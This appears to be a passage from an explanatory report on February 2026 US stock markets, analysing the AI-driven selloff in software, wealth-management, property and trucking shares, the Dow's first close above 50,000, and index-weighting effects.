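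But AI can be very useful without making much money for the companies that pay for the data centers. If several developers sell models of similar quality, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. A software company can then lose its subscribers to a service that earns its owner very little. Equipment may also become outdated before it has paid for itself. *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the economist Ed Yardeni, who argued that AI hardware and models were themselves becoming obsolete very quickly.

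A rough calculation shows how far apart the two outcomes are. Suppose that the four companies spend $600 billion in one year, that everything they buy lasts six years, and that their shareholders want a return of 10% a year. The extra cash profit C that they need in each of the six years is

C = $600 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁶) ≈ $138 billion

If the equipment lasts only three years, C rises to about $241 billion. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because buildings last much longer than chips and some of Amazon's budget goes to warehouses and satellites. For comparison, the Microsoft division that includes its office software, LinkedIn and its business applications had revenue of $34.1 billion in the December quarter, or about $136 billion a year. AI companies could therefore take enough revenue to ruin many smaller software companies and still earn far too little to repay one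 year of spending.

Of the two fears, replacement mainly threatened ServiceNow and Salesforce, while poor returns mainly threatened Amazon. Amazon would even gain if Anthropic took customers from software companies, because Anthropic trains Claude in Amazon's data centers. But Salesforce, Adobe and Thomson Reuters had also signed new cloud agreements with Amazon, and they might buy less computing power if their own sales shrank.

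Microsoft was exposed to both dangers, because it sells office software by the seat and builds data centers. Its cloud business offers some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large contracts with Azure, so if customers moved from Microsoft's software to theirs, Microsoft would recover part of what it lost. Microsoft would fare worst if AI became good enough to reduce the number of office-software seats but sold too cheaply to pay for the data centers.

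A share price also reflects many possible futures at once. An investor who sees some chance that AI replaces software and some chance that AI disappoints can reasonably pay less for both Salesforce and Amazon, even if the two never happen together. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank argued that, as recently as October, investors had priced almost every technology company as a winner. If so, they had assumed that neither fear would come true, and shares in both groups could fall as soon as they began to doubt that.

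### What the trillion-dollar figures cover

At least six estimates of the losses circulated in February, most of them around $1 trillion or more, but they cover different companies and dates. LongPort, citing FactSet data, gives a total for six large companies, and Tiger Brokers' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* gives one for the companies in a State Street software fund.

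| Loss in market value | Companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $1 trillion | Companies held by IGV | Seven days to about February 4 | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | January 28 to February 5 | Singh and Ahmed |
| $1.35 trillion | Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | About one week to February 6 | LongPort |
| Nearly $1.5 trillion | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | From January 28 or a later peak to about February 13 | Wittenstein and Vlastelica |
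| $1.6 trillion | Companies held by State Street's software fund | Since the start of 2026 | Tiger Brokers |
| $2 trillion | Software companies, as estimated by J.P. Morgan | Not given | Pringle |

Adding these figures together counts some losses twice, because Microsoft is in both the software totals and the totals for large companies. Its $357 billion loss on January 29 makes up more than a third of the $1 trillion that the S&P 500 software index lost by February 5. Microsoft's fall followed its results and came a day before Anthropic released the plug-ins, so the plug-ins cannot explain the whole trillion. The nearly $1.5 trillion figure covers only four of the Magnificent Seven and measures some of them from a peak, which makes the loss look larger than it would if all four were measured from a single date.

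Bloomberg reported that software companies had lost as much as $1 trillion over seven days. *The ‘dumb money’ steps in as traders lose $1 trillion* (Edwards, 2026) cited Bloomberg but attributed the entire loss to February 4. IGV fell 1.8% that day, and for a fall of that size to produce a $1 trillion loss, the companies would have to be worth about $55 trillion, or 17 times as much as Microsoft.

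A report that IGV fell nearly 20% in one week seems to give the fund's loss for the year to date instead. IGV lost 15% in January, 4.6% on February 3 and 1.8% on February 4, which compounds to about 20% even without its fall on Monday, February 2. The Goldman Sachs group of software shares was down 19% for the year on February 4, according to Fortune (2026). Tiger Brokers' *'Software-mageddon' leaves investors bargain-hunting but wary* gives a one-week loss of 13% for the S&P 500 software and services index, a figure that includes Microsoft's fall after its results.

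### Was the fall in software shares overdone?

The best evidence that investors had overreacted was that the companies' businesses had hardly changed. Ford and Reinicke pointed out that ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed earnings forecasts or told investors they were losing customers to AI. Bret Kenwell of the trading platform eToro noted that many software companies were still growing and that analysts were raising forecasts for them. He thought investors were selling the whole industry without asking which companies were worth owning.

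However, Easton and colleagues report that 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts so far that season, compared with 85% of technology companies overall. Software companies' own AI products were also selling slowly. Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, about 3% of the number for the office software itself. But it added over 160% more Copilot seats that quarter than a year earlier.

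Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs gave a more fundamental reply, that good results in the near term often cannot disprove a long-term risk. The standard formula for valuing a steadily growing business shows why:

Price = D / (r − g)

Here D is the cash shareholders will receive next year, r is the yearly return they require and g is the rate at which the cash grows from then on. If D is $1, r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth $25. If investors decide AI will reduce long-term growth to 4%, the price falls 20% to $20, even though next year's profit stays the same. Software shares had lost about that much since the start of the year. Even if ServiceNow beat every forecast for 2026, investors might still not know which growth rate was right.

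The same formula makes it hard to prove that the fall was justified, because a small change in an unobservable growth rate can support almost any price. Anthropic's legal plug-in provided very little information about how fast software companies would grow over the next 20 years. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage Jonestrading thought the fall was not an overreaction, because investors had recently begun to see AI do in practice what people had predicted for two years. That is a better argument for a lower price than the plug-in alone, but it is not enough to work out how much lower the price should be.

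Some investors looked to earlier falls for guidance. Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reports that software shares had trailed the S&P 500 by almost 24 percentage points over three months, close to the worst gap in three decades. Nick Giorgi of Alpine Macro said that such extreme falls had usually been good times to buy. But by February 4 the S&P 500 software group had fallen only a little over 25% from its October peak, less than the 32.5% that Jeffrey Yale Rubin of Birinyi Associates calculated as the average fall in its bear markets.

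Kenwell also thought that even if software companies kept growing, investors might pay less for each dollar of their profits than before. Good companies could then survive the arrival of AI agents without their shares returning to their old prices.

Thomson Reuters later worked with Anthropic, whose plug-in had set off the record fall in Thomson Reuters' shares. Anthropic released a larger set of legal tools and let users connect Claude to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI legal assistant, as well as to DocuSign and Harvey, according to The Decoder. A lawyer who reaches CoCounsel through Claude is still a Thomson Reuters customer, but now spends part of the working day using Claude, and Anthropic can compete for the same budget.

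## 6 to 10 February: the Dow closes above 50,000

On Friday, February 6, 2026, the Dow rose 1,206.95 points, or 2.5%, to close at 50,115.67. Technology shares rose too. The Nasdaq Composite gained 2.2%, and the S&P 500 gained 2%, its best day since May 2025. *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time* (Choe, 2026) names the chip designers Nvidia, up 7.8%, and Broadcom, up 7.1%, as the biggest contributors to the S&P 500's gain. Even software shares recovered a little, with the software fund IGV up 3.5%.

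Some reports gave the impression that the Dow passed 50,000 while technology shares were falling. Cingari (2026), in *Dow Jones Tops 50,000 For First Time Ever, Decoupling From Tech*, wrote that the index set its record while technology "sold off sharply". Technology did sell off sharply that week, but not on Friday, when the Dow set the record. The table separates Friday from the four days before it, using closing levels and weekly changes from Dow Jones Newswires' *DJIA Rises 2.50% This Week to 50115.67, Record Close Today* (2026) and Briefing.com's *DJIA hits record highs as tech attempts to regain footing* (2026).

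| | Monday to Thursday | Friday | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 0.0% | +2.5% | +2.5% |
| S&P 500 | −2.0% | +2.0% | −0.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.9% | +2.2% | −1.8% |

At Thursday's close the Dow was only 16 points above the previous Friday's close. Almost all of its lead over the Nasdaq Composite for the week came from the Nasdaq's fall over those four days. The Dow made almost all of its own gain on Friday, when both indexes rose.

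The split was clearest in the middle of the week. On Tuesday, February 3, investors sold shares of legal publishers and software companies. By the close, the Dow was up 0.7% since Friday, while the Nasdaq Composite was down nearly 1%. Early on Wednesday afternoon, the Nasdaq Composite was down 2.1% and the Dow 0.2%, according to Briefing.com's *Dow Slips ~90 Points as GS, NVDA, CAT Weigh; Amgen Surges* (2026). The Dow then recovered to finish higher. By Cingari's count, the Dow beat the Nasdaq 100 on seven consecutive trading days through the day of the record, its longest such run in nearly four years.

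On Friday, investors favored companies that receive AI spending over those that pay for it. An index of chipmakers rose 5.7%, helped by the spending plan Amazon had announced the evening before. Amazon fell 5.6%, Alphabet 2.5% and Meta 1.3%, and the two S&P 500 sectors that contain them were the only ones of 11 to fall. Shares with little connection to AI also did well. The Russell 2000 gained 3.6% and United Airlines 9.3%, after a consumer confidence survey was better than economists expected.

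The Dow set two more records the following week, both by small margins. It rose 20.20 points to 50,135.87 on Monday, February 9, and 52.27 points to 50,188.14 on Tuesday, February 10. *Dow Hits Another Record at Start of Busy Data Week* (Torres, 2026) described money managers buying heavily into cyclical shares in the hope of faster growth and a few interest rate cuts. But Monday's gain required only a $3.28 rise in the combined price of the 30 shares, which a 0.35% rise in Goldman Sachs alone would have produced. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%, so that record, unlike Friday's, coincided with falling technology shares. The whole market fell on February 12.

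### Which companies supplied the gain

Every $1 change in a member's share price moved the Dow by about 6.16 points, so we can calculate each member's contribution from its price change. On February 6 Nvidia rose $13.53 and added 83 points. Microsoft rose $7.47 and added 46, while Amazon fell $12.37 and took away 76. Together the three added a net 53 of the day's 1,207 points. The Dow reached 50,000 mostly because other shares rose, though chipmakers may have led the market. The Dow members that rose the most that afternoon were Nvidia, Caterpillar, 3M, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Washington Times (2026).

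Caterpillar and Amgen, a drug company, supplied just over half of the Dow's gain of about 900 points in the four trading days between the closes of February 3 and February 9. Caterpillar's shares rose from $702.89 to $742.12, adding 242 points to the index. Amgen's rose from $338.59 to $375.82, adding 229 points, most of them on February 4. Nvidia added 60 points, and Goldman Sachs added only 29 despite having the largest weight in the index.

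*Dow Jones 30 Industrial*, a price list on the German website finanzen.net, gives the closing prices of all 30 companies for February 9 and 10, so a complete account of February 10 is possible.

| Members | Combined change in share price | Effect on the Dow, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Travelers, American Express, Visa, JPMorgan Chase | +$13.47 | +82.9 |
| Honeywell, 3M, Sherwin-Williams, Caterpillar, Boeing | +$8.83 | +54.4 |
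| Home Depot | +$8.68 | +53.4 |
| Eleven others, including Disney and Walmart | −$1.14 | −7.0 |
| Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Salesforce, IBM, Cisco | −$10.18 | −62.7 |
| Amgen | −$11.17 | −68.8 |
| All 30 | +$8.49 | +52.3 |

Home Depot's 2.3% rise added slightly more to the Dow than the index's whole net gain, so the Dow would not have set a record that day without it. Amgen's fall erased almost a third of what the stock had added to the index since February 3. A record this narrow depends on which few companies have good news, and is very weak evidence about the market as a whole.

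The Wall Street Journal reported that Goldman Sachs, Caterpillar, IBM, American Express and JPMorgan Chase, in that order, contributed most to the Dow's climb from 40,000. It credited a strong economy and falling interest rates.

### Membership or price weighting?

The Dow can beat the Nasdaq Composite because it holds different companies or because it weights them by share price. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Dow to 50k* (2026) partly credits the weighting for the Dow's good start to the year.

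One way to measure the effect of price weighting is to give the Dow's 30 companies equal weights and see how much of its lead over the Nasdaq Composite remains. On February 10 the Dow rose 0.10% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.59%, a lead of 0.69 percentage points. The 30 companies gained 0.08% on a simple average. By this measure, the Dow's choice of companies accounts for 0.67 points of the lead, and price weighting for less than 0.03.

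The known prices of Caterpillar, Amgen, Nvidia and Goldman Sachs allow a rougher estimate for February 3 to February 9. The Dow rose 1.8% in that period, while its other 26 companies together rose 0.9%, weighted by price. Assuming their simple average was also 0.9%, an equal-weighted Dow would have gained about 1.6%, which means price weighting added roughly a quarter of a point. In the week to February 6, the Dow led the Nasdaq Composite by 4.3 points. Even if price weighting contributed twice as much that week, the Dow's membership would still explain nearly nine-tenths of the lead.

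The longer record looks similar. The finanzen.net list also gives each company's change over six months, from which the simple average gain works out at 10.3% and the price-weighted gain at 11.1%. (These changes appear to be in euros, which lowers all of them in about the same proportion and barely affects the gap.)

The answer depends heavily on the choice of equal weighting for the comparison, though. The Nasdaq Composite weights companies by market value. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon are worth more than the other 26 members of the Dow combined, and on February 10 they fell by an average of about 0.5%, weighted by size. If they had made up 60% of a Dow weighted by market value, and the other 26 had gained 0.17%, their simple average, the index would have fallen about 0.24% and its lead over the Nasdaq Composite would have been half as large. By this measure, the weighting method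 accounted for about half the lead and membership for the rest.

The two results are compatible. The Dow benefited because its method gives the largest technology companies little weight, and equal weights would have done that just as well. The high share prices of Goldman Sachs and Caterpillar, which commentators often mention, made little further difference in these few days. Equal weighting also helped in the S&P 500, whose equal-weighted version was 4.2 percentage points ahead of the standard one for the year, according to *BofA’s Hartnett says midcaps best play ahead of US midterms* (Ponthus, 2026). On Thursday's closing prices, that implies a gain of about 3.5%, compared with 1.8% for the Dow, so the Dow was well behind the typical large company the day before its record.

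### Fifty thousand in proportion

The Dow first closed above 40,000 on May 17, 2024, at 40,003.59, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *The Dow's 1,000-Point Milestones*. It then rose 25.3% to 50,115.67 in 431 trading days, the fewest it has taken to gain 10,000 points. But each 10,000 points is a smaller percentage gain than the last, as *The Dow Hits 50,000!* (2026) pointed out on the index owner's Indexology Blog the day the Dow closed above 50,000. The dates and day counts in the table come from Preston (2026), and the growth rates assume 252 trading days in a year.

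| Milestone | First close above it | Trading days since the previous one | Gain required | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | January 25, 2017 | 5,992 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 30,000 | November 24, 2020 | 966 | 50% | 11.2% |
| 40,000 | May 17, 2024 | 874 | 33% | 8.6% |
| 50,000 | February 6, 2026 | 431 | 25% | 13.9% |

At the previous stretch's growth rate of 8.6% a year, a 25% gain would have taken about 680 trading days. The smaller percentage gain therefore accounts for a little under half of the drop from 874 days to 431, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

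Large point moves are also less impressive than they sound. The Dow's 1,207-point rise on February 6 was its biggest one-day point gain since April 9, 2025, but it had risen by a larger percentage as recently as May 12 of that year. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright notes that a 1,000-point move was now only 2%, and that going from 47,000 to 50,000 was about the same percentage gain as going from 16,000 to 17,000 in 2013.

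### President Trump's claims and the objections

Within hours, President Trump wrote "CONGRATULATIONS AMERICA!" on social media, as ABC News' *Dow closes above 50,000 for the first time ever* (2026) reported. In related posts he credited his "Great TARIFFS", according to an article in The Washington Times (2026) five days later. In his State of the Union address on February 24, he said that "the Dow Jones broke 50,000 four years ahead of schedule" and that the S&P 500 had reached the 7,000 mark years early.

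The Dow had risen 15.2% since Trump's inauguration in January 2025, but it was already at 43,488 by then, about a third of the way through its climb from 40,000. The tariffs are a poor explanation for the rest. The Dow fell almost 11% in the four trading days after he announced them on April 2, 2025, and jumped on April 9, when he suspended most of them. By the time of the record, it was 18.7% above its level before the announcement. This shows that the tariffs did not prevent a recovery, but not that they caused one.

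"Four years ahead of schedule" implies a scheduled date of early 2030, which the Dow would have met by growing only 2.8% a year from the inauguration. It has grown by an average of about 5.6% a year since 1896, excluding dividends. At that rate it would have reached 50,000 in the summer of 2027, about a year and a half later than it did.

In UnHerd (2026) the day after the speech, the writer John Rapley called the milestone "an incredibly shaky hook" for the administration's achievements. By then the Dow was back below 50,000 and the S&P 500 below 7,000. Rapley added that US shares had stayed within a narrow range since late October, while markets in the rest of the world had gained an average of 9% since the start of the year.

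Analysts cited by The Washington Times thought the 50,000 mark mattered mainly for its psychological effect on investors. Hamish Preston, who heads US equities at the company that runs the Dow, acknowledges in *TalkingPoints* that people often view such thresholds as symbolic, but argues that the index remains relevant.

Economic news from the same few days shows how loosely a stock index is tied to the economy. On February 10, the date of the third record, the government reported that retail sales were flat in December, though economists had expected a 0.4% rise. In *DOW Jones Pushes Record Higher*, Alarcon (2026) saw this as a sign of growing strain on lower- and middle-income households. In the consumer survey that helped shares on February 6, confidence improved most among people who own shares, while Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, said it remained at "dismal levels" among those who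 do not. The survey's interviews ended on the Monday of that week, before the worst of the week's losses.

Matt Dmytryszyn of Composition Wealth told CNN that the record showed the market broadening beyond technology to financial, industrial and health care companies. Yardeni QuickTakes, a research service run by the economist Ed Yardeni, pointed out that the Dow's sister index of transport companies had also reached a record. Under an old rule known as Dow theory, a rise is more trustworthy when both indexes take part, because companies that make goods and companies that deliver them should prosper together. The transport index is better evidence than the 50,000 mark because it covers companies outside the Dow's 30. But it is also small and price-weighted, and airline shares had just had an exceptional day.

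Dmytryszyn's point about broadening is better supported, and the evidence for it is stronger in other indexes than in the Dow. By February 6, shares of medium-sized US companies were up 8.5% for the year and the Russell 2000 was up 7.6%, while the Dow was up 4.3% and the Nasdaq Composite was down 0.9%.

### "Long Detroit, Short Davos"

On the morning of the record, reporters quoted new advice from Michael Hartnett, the chief investment strategist at Bank of America, to go "Long Detroit, Short Davos". He wanted clients to own shares in smaller companies that depend on the domestic economy, represented by Detroit, and to bet that shares in giant global companies would fall. Davos, which represented the global companies, is the Swiss resort where executives and politicians meet each January.

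Cingari presented the slogan alongside the week's fears about AI, but Hartnett had taken the position earlier. In *Bull Risks*, a BofA Securities note dated January 15, his team was already long "Main St", through funds of small and medium-sized companies, homebuilders, retailers and transport companies, and short "Wall St", through a fund of the very largest companies. Hartnett (2026) was using the Detroit slogan in his weekly note, *The Flow Show*, by January 26, before Anthropic released its plug-ins.

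His main argument was political. President Trump's approval ratings were low and congressional elections were due in November, so the administration was trying to bring down the cost of living. Hartnett expected it to press oil producers on energy prices, drugmakers on medicine prices, banks on credit card rates and technology companies on the electricity their data centers use. This would reduce profit margins at the largest companies. Smaller companies would escape most of the pressure and benefit from a boom before the elections.

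He also argued that the largest technology companies had become worse businesses to own. They used to need few physical assets, which left plenty of cash to buy back their own shares. Ponthus reports Hartnett's estimate that their spending on AI would reach about $670 billion in 2026, or 96% of their cash flow, up from 40% three years earlier. Hartnett's team wrote that these companies no longer had the strongest finances or bought back the most shares. UBS made nearly the same calculation four days later when it downgraded technology shares.

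Third, small companies had trailed large ones by 3.2% a year over ten years, and Hartnett found a wider gap only in 1956 and 1999. He compared the situation to the 1970s, when an earlier group of favored large companies peaked in 1972 and small companies became the best investment a few years later.

The political argument is the hardest to apply, because Hartnett changed his conditions for abandoning the trade. In January he wrote that the trade would become harder to hold if Trump's approval had not improved by the end of March. In February he proposed holding it until approval went up. Both conditions have some logic, since an unpopular president has reason to keep putting pressure on large companies but may also lose the elections and the power to stimulate the economy. Together, though, they give an investor a reason to sell whichever way the polls move.

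Hartnett's list of shares to bet against is also hard to reconcile with his approval of a move "from AI spenders to beneficiaries". Jain (2026), in *BofA Says 'Stay Long Detroit, Short Davos' Amid Trump's Affordability Push*, reports both the quote and the list, which includes Nvidia, Tesla and Palantir. Nvidia benefits more directly from AI spending than any other company, and its shares rose nearly 8% that same day.

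The Dow's record was weak support for Hartnett's recommendation, although the two appeared together in the news. The Dow contains no small companies, and Goldman Sachs, a Wall Street bank, had done the most to lift it from 40,000. The gains in small and medium-sized companies since the start of the year were much closer to what Hartnett had predicted. His optimism about them was qualified. His team's gauge of investor sentiment, which runs from 0 to 10 and signals "sell" above 8, had reached 9.6, its highest since March 2006.

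## 10 to 27 February: selling spreads beyond software

On Tuesday, February 10, 2026, the Dow set its third record in three trading days, and investors began selling shares of wealth managers. They sold commercial property firms on Wednesday and trucking companies on Thursday, in each case because they thought AI might take over part of these companies' work. Shares of insurance brokers had already tumbled after a program tied to OpenAI appeared, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica. Jade Rahmani, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, called the pattern the "AI scare trade".

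### From wealth managers to truckers

Wealth managers' shares fell after Altruist, a startup that runs a brokerage for independent financial advisers, added tax planning to its AI product, Hazel. Altruist's *Hazel can now transform complex returns into personalized tax insights in minutes* (2026) describes a tool that reads a client's tax forms, pay slips, emails and meeting notes to work out a tax strategy. Charles Schwab, Raymond James and LPL Financial each fell more than 7%, their worst performance since the previous April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). Morgan Stanley, which also has a large investment bank, fell only 2.8%, according to Bhandari's *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials*.

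Hazel is a tool for advisers, so it does not replace them directly. Altruist also sells it to firms that keep clients' money with another broker. The less direct danger to Schwab and LPL was that advisers who could each serve many more clients might compete by cutting fees. Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*, thought investors feared lower fees in the long run and a loss of customers to rivals. Either effect would take some time to show up in profits.

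These losses did not directly lower the Dow, because Schwab, Raymond James and LPL are not among its 30 members.

Wednesday's selling had no obvious trigger. CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle, which arrange leases and sales of commercial buildings, fell 12%, and their competitor Cushman & Wakefield fell 14%, according to Freund and Bonilla Ramos in *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’*. AI could automate some of the brokers' work, and it could reduce demand for offices if their clients employ fewer people. Brendan Lynch of Barclays said the risks were pertinent but had not changed since the day before. CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, said any loss of demand for offices would take a long time to unfold.

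A month later, the German broadcaster DW found that the property firms' market values had hardly moved since the shares fell. This is some evidence that investors had changed their minds about the business, because the shares should have recovered if investors had simply panicked and then calmed down. By then, however, a war had unsettled the whole market.

A press release from Algorhythm Holdings, which used to sell karaoke machines as the Singing Machine Company, triggered the selling on Thursday, February 12. The company had quarterly sales of less than $2 million, and reports put its market value at $3 million or $6 million. It now owned SemiCab, a business that uses AI to plan truck routes. Trucks are thought to make about a third of their trips empty because the next load is somewhere else. Algorhythm said that SemiCab had cut empty miles by 70% and that customers could increase their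 freight volumes by 300% to 400% without a matching increase in staff.

C.H. Robinson, which finds trucks for companies with goods to move, fell as much as 24% during the day and closed down 15%. Landstar lost 16%, its worst day ever. The Dow Jones Transportation Average, whose record the previous week had encouraged followers of Dow theory, fell 4%, and 17 of its 20 members lost a combined $17.4 billion, according to Dezember and Berger in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*. Algorhythm did not cause all of these losses, because the S&P 500 fell 1.6% the same day and the transport index also includes airlines and railroads.

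SemiCab handled a few thousand loads a month in India and had no software customers yet in the United States, while C.H. Robinson managed more than 100,000 shipments a day. In SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*, Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that SemiCab would disrupt the industry but thought it fairly likely that someone would eventually try. Brandon Oglenski of Barclays thought the falls were out of proportion to the risk and recommended buying C.H. Robinson.

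Investors did make some distinctions, though. Companies that arrange transport fell much further than companies that own many of the vehicles.

| Mainly arrange transport | Change on February 12 | Own large fleets | Change on February 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landstar | −16% | J.B. Hunt | −5.1% |
| C.H. Robinson | −15% | DHL | −4.9% |
| Expeditors | −13% | Ryder | −4.3% |
| Kuehne + Nagel | −13% | | |
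| DSV | −11% | | |

Software that matches loads with trucks threatens freight brokers, but it could help truck owners keep their trucks full. The sizes of the share price falls fit that reasoning, even if the press release was a poor reason to sell that morning. The fall in Expeditors fits less well, because the company arranges air and ocean freight and has little to do with trucks.

The news behind each fall became less substantial within ten days. New plug-ins from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, preceded the fall of February 3. Altruist was a startup with a working product, the property firms' shares fell on no particular news, and Algorhythm had issued a press release. Dennis Dick of Stock Trader Network told Bhandari that traders were selling first and asking questions later. A small piece of news can reasonably move a price if it makes investors notice a risk they had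 ignored, but the size of the fall then reflects how worried they already were rather than how important the news was.

### February 12: the Dow falls with technology

The Dow fell 669 points, or 1.3%, on February 12 to close at 49,451.98. It had closed above 50,000 on just four days. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 2%, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

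AppLovin, whose software places advertisements in apps, fell 19.7% although its profit had beaten forecasts. Its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, complained of a "disconnect" between investors' mood and the state of the business. Cisco, a Dow member that makes networking equipment, also beat forecasts but fell 12.3% after warning that its profit margin might shrink. Analysts suspected that the cause was the rising price of memory chips, which builders of AI data centers were buying in huge quantities. On the same day South Korea's main stock index rose 3.1%, helped by the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, whose revenue was rising because of the AI boom.

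Some shares rose. Equinix, which owns data centers, gained 10.4% after forecasting strong demand for 2026, although its latest results missed expectations. Walmart gained 3.8% and supported the S&P 500 more than any other company, and McDonald's gained 2.7% after strong results.

Some Dow shares held up, including Walmart and McDonald's. But a 669-point drop in the index requires a combined fall of about $109 in its 30 share prices. Goldman Sachs, the highest-priced member, would have had to lose nearly 12% to cause that drop alone.

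The Dow lost two-thirds as much as the Nasdaq Composite that day, so it offered limited protection from the fall in technology shares but did not hold its value. Government bonds did better, as the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from 4.18% to 4.10%, which would raise the price of a new ten-year bond by about 0.6%. Gold, often a refuge, fell along with silver and cryptocurrencies.

*Stocks Sell Off on AI Whack-a-Mole* (Buchbinder and Turnquist, 2026) reports that the Dow fell about as much as the S&P 500 over the whole week, losing 1.2% against 1.3%. Buchbinder and Turnquist are strategists at LPL, one of the companies that fell after Altruist's announcement. They also report that the equal-weighted S&P 500 reached record highs that week and beat the standard version by nearly two percentage points, which implies a gain of about half a percent. Holding a wide range of ordinary companies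 therefore protected investors better than holding the Dow's 30.

On Friday, February 13, the selling stopped. A report that inflation had slowed helped steady the market, and some stocks that had fallen the day before recovered part of their losses, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/13/2026* (2026). The Dow gained 0.1%.

### February 23: tariffs and another round of AI fears

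On February 20 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's broadest tariffs, and the Dow rose 0.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.9%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026). Trump announced a 10% replacement tariff the same day and raised it to 15% the next day. On Monday, February 23, the Dow fell 821 points, or 1.7%, while the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%.

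AI again contributed to the drop. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) describes a new Anthropic tool that searches a company's code for security flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. CrowdStrike, a security company, fell 9.8%. Its main product detects attacks on running computers rather than flaws in source code, so investors must have been thinking about what Anthropic might build next. AppLovin lost another 9.1%, bringing its loss for the year to 43.5%.

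IBM fell 13% after Anthropic described new programming abilities in Claude Code, its coding agent. This put extra pressure on the Dow, according to a CNBC report cited in Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*. The Dow includes IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, so it was exposed to the fall in software and computer services shares, even if it benefited from holding few of the other technology giants.

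On Sunday, February 22, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imagined account of an economic disaster caused by rapid advances in AI. Many investors read it that weekend. An earlier essay by Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had compared the moment to the weeks before the pandemic reached the United States. By the end of the month, X users had viewed Shumer's essay 85 million times, according to Fortune (2026). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the Citrini scenario ignored basic economics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

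Monday's fall can't be divided neatly among tariffs, Anthropic's products and the essay. The largest individual losses point to AI, since import tariffs don't directly affect CrowdStrike or AppLovin. But some big falls had nothing to do with tariffs or AI. United Airlines lost 5.2% because a snowstorm had canceled thousands of flights.

Investors also kept selling shares of companies that had lent to software businesses. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that makes such loans, fell 3.4% on February 23 and was down 30.1% for the year. If software companies lose customers, some may be unable to repay their debts. Strategists at UBS had warned on February 12 that defaults among weaker borrowers could make borrowing more expensive for strong companies too, including those building data centers. In a case they considered less likely, the harm AI did to other companies would end up cutting off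 funding for AI.

The S&P 500 recovered Monday's loss within two days. Nvidia and other technology companies led the rise on Wednesday, February 25, according to *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon* (Choe, 2026).

### Nvidia's results and Block's layoffs

That evening Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, and forecast $78 billion for the following quarter. Data centers brought in $62.3 billion of the total (NVIDIA, 2026). Revenue exceeded analysts' estimates by about $3 billion, and the forecast exceeded them by about $5 billion.

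Nvidia reported some of the best results in the history of the chip industry. Its shares rose as much as 3% in late trading and then fell 5.5% on Thursday, according to The Motley Fool's *Is This the Reason Nvidia Lost 5% Today?* (2026). They fell another 4.2% on Friday, bringing the two-day loss to about 9.5%.

One explanation is that investors already expected strong results, because Amazon, Alphabet and others had published their spending plans weeks before, and a large part of that money goes to Nvidia. Nguyen, in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, also quotes Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, who thought the doubts about Nvidia concerned later years. Nvidia's customers had little cash left over after their spending. If capital spending already takes nearly all of their operating cash flow, as UBS had estimated, they must borrow more for it to keep growing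 faster than that cash flow, and Nvidia's strong quarter did not show whether they would.

Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen found it odd that investors seemed to expect both that AI would destroy software companies and that demand for AI hardware would drop. This is harder to explain than the puzzle about Amazon and Salesforce. AI can replace software and still earn Amazon a poor return, because competition may hold down the price of AI services. But Nvidia is paid when it sells the chip, and AI that did the work of the software industry would need many chips. Nvidia would suffer only if its customers ran out of money, found cheaper chips or got much more work out of each one.

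On Thursday, the winners and losers switched places for the day. Salesforce rose 4% after reporting a higher profit than analysts expected, and most shares were rising even as Nvidia dragged the S&P 500 down, according to 2 News' *Financial Markets Wall Street*.

On Friday, February 27, Salesforce fell 2.3%, and Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with money in software companies, fell 8.6%. The Dow also fell, by 521 points. Wholesale prices had risen 2.9% over the year, compared with the 1.6% economists expected, and oil prices were climbing because of tension between the United States and Iran.

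Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, rose 16.8% that day after announcing that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, wrote that a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, according to the Daily Herald's *US stocks sink and oil prices rise*.

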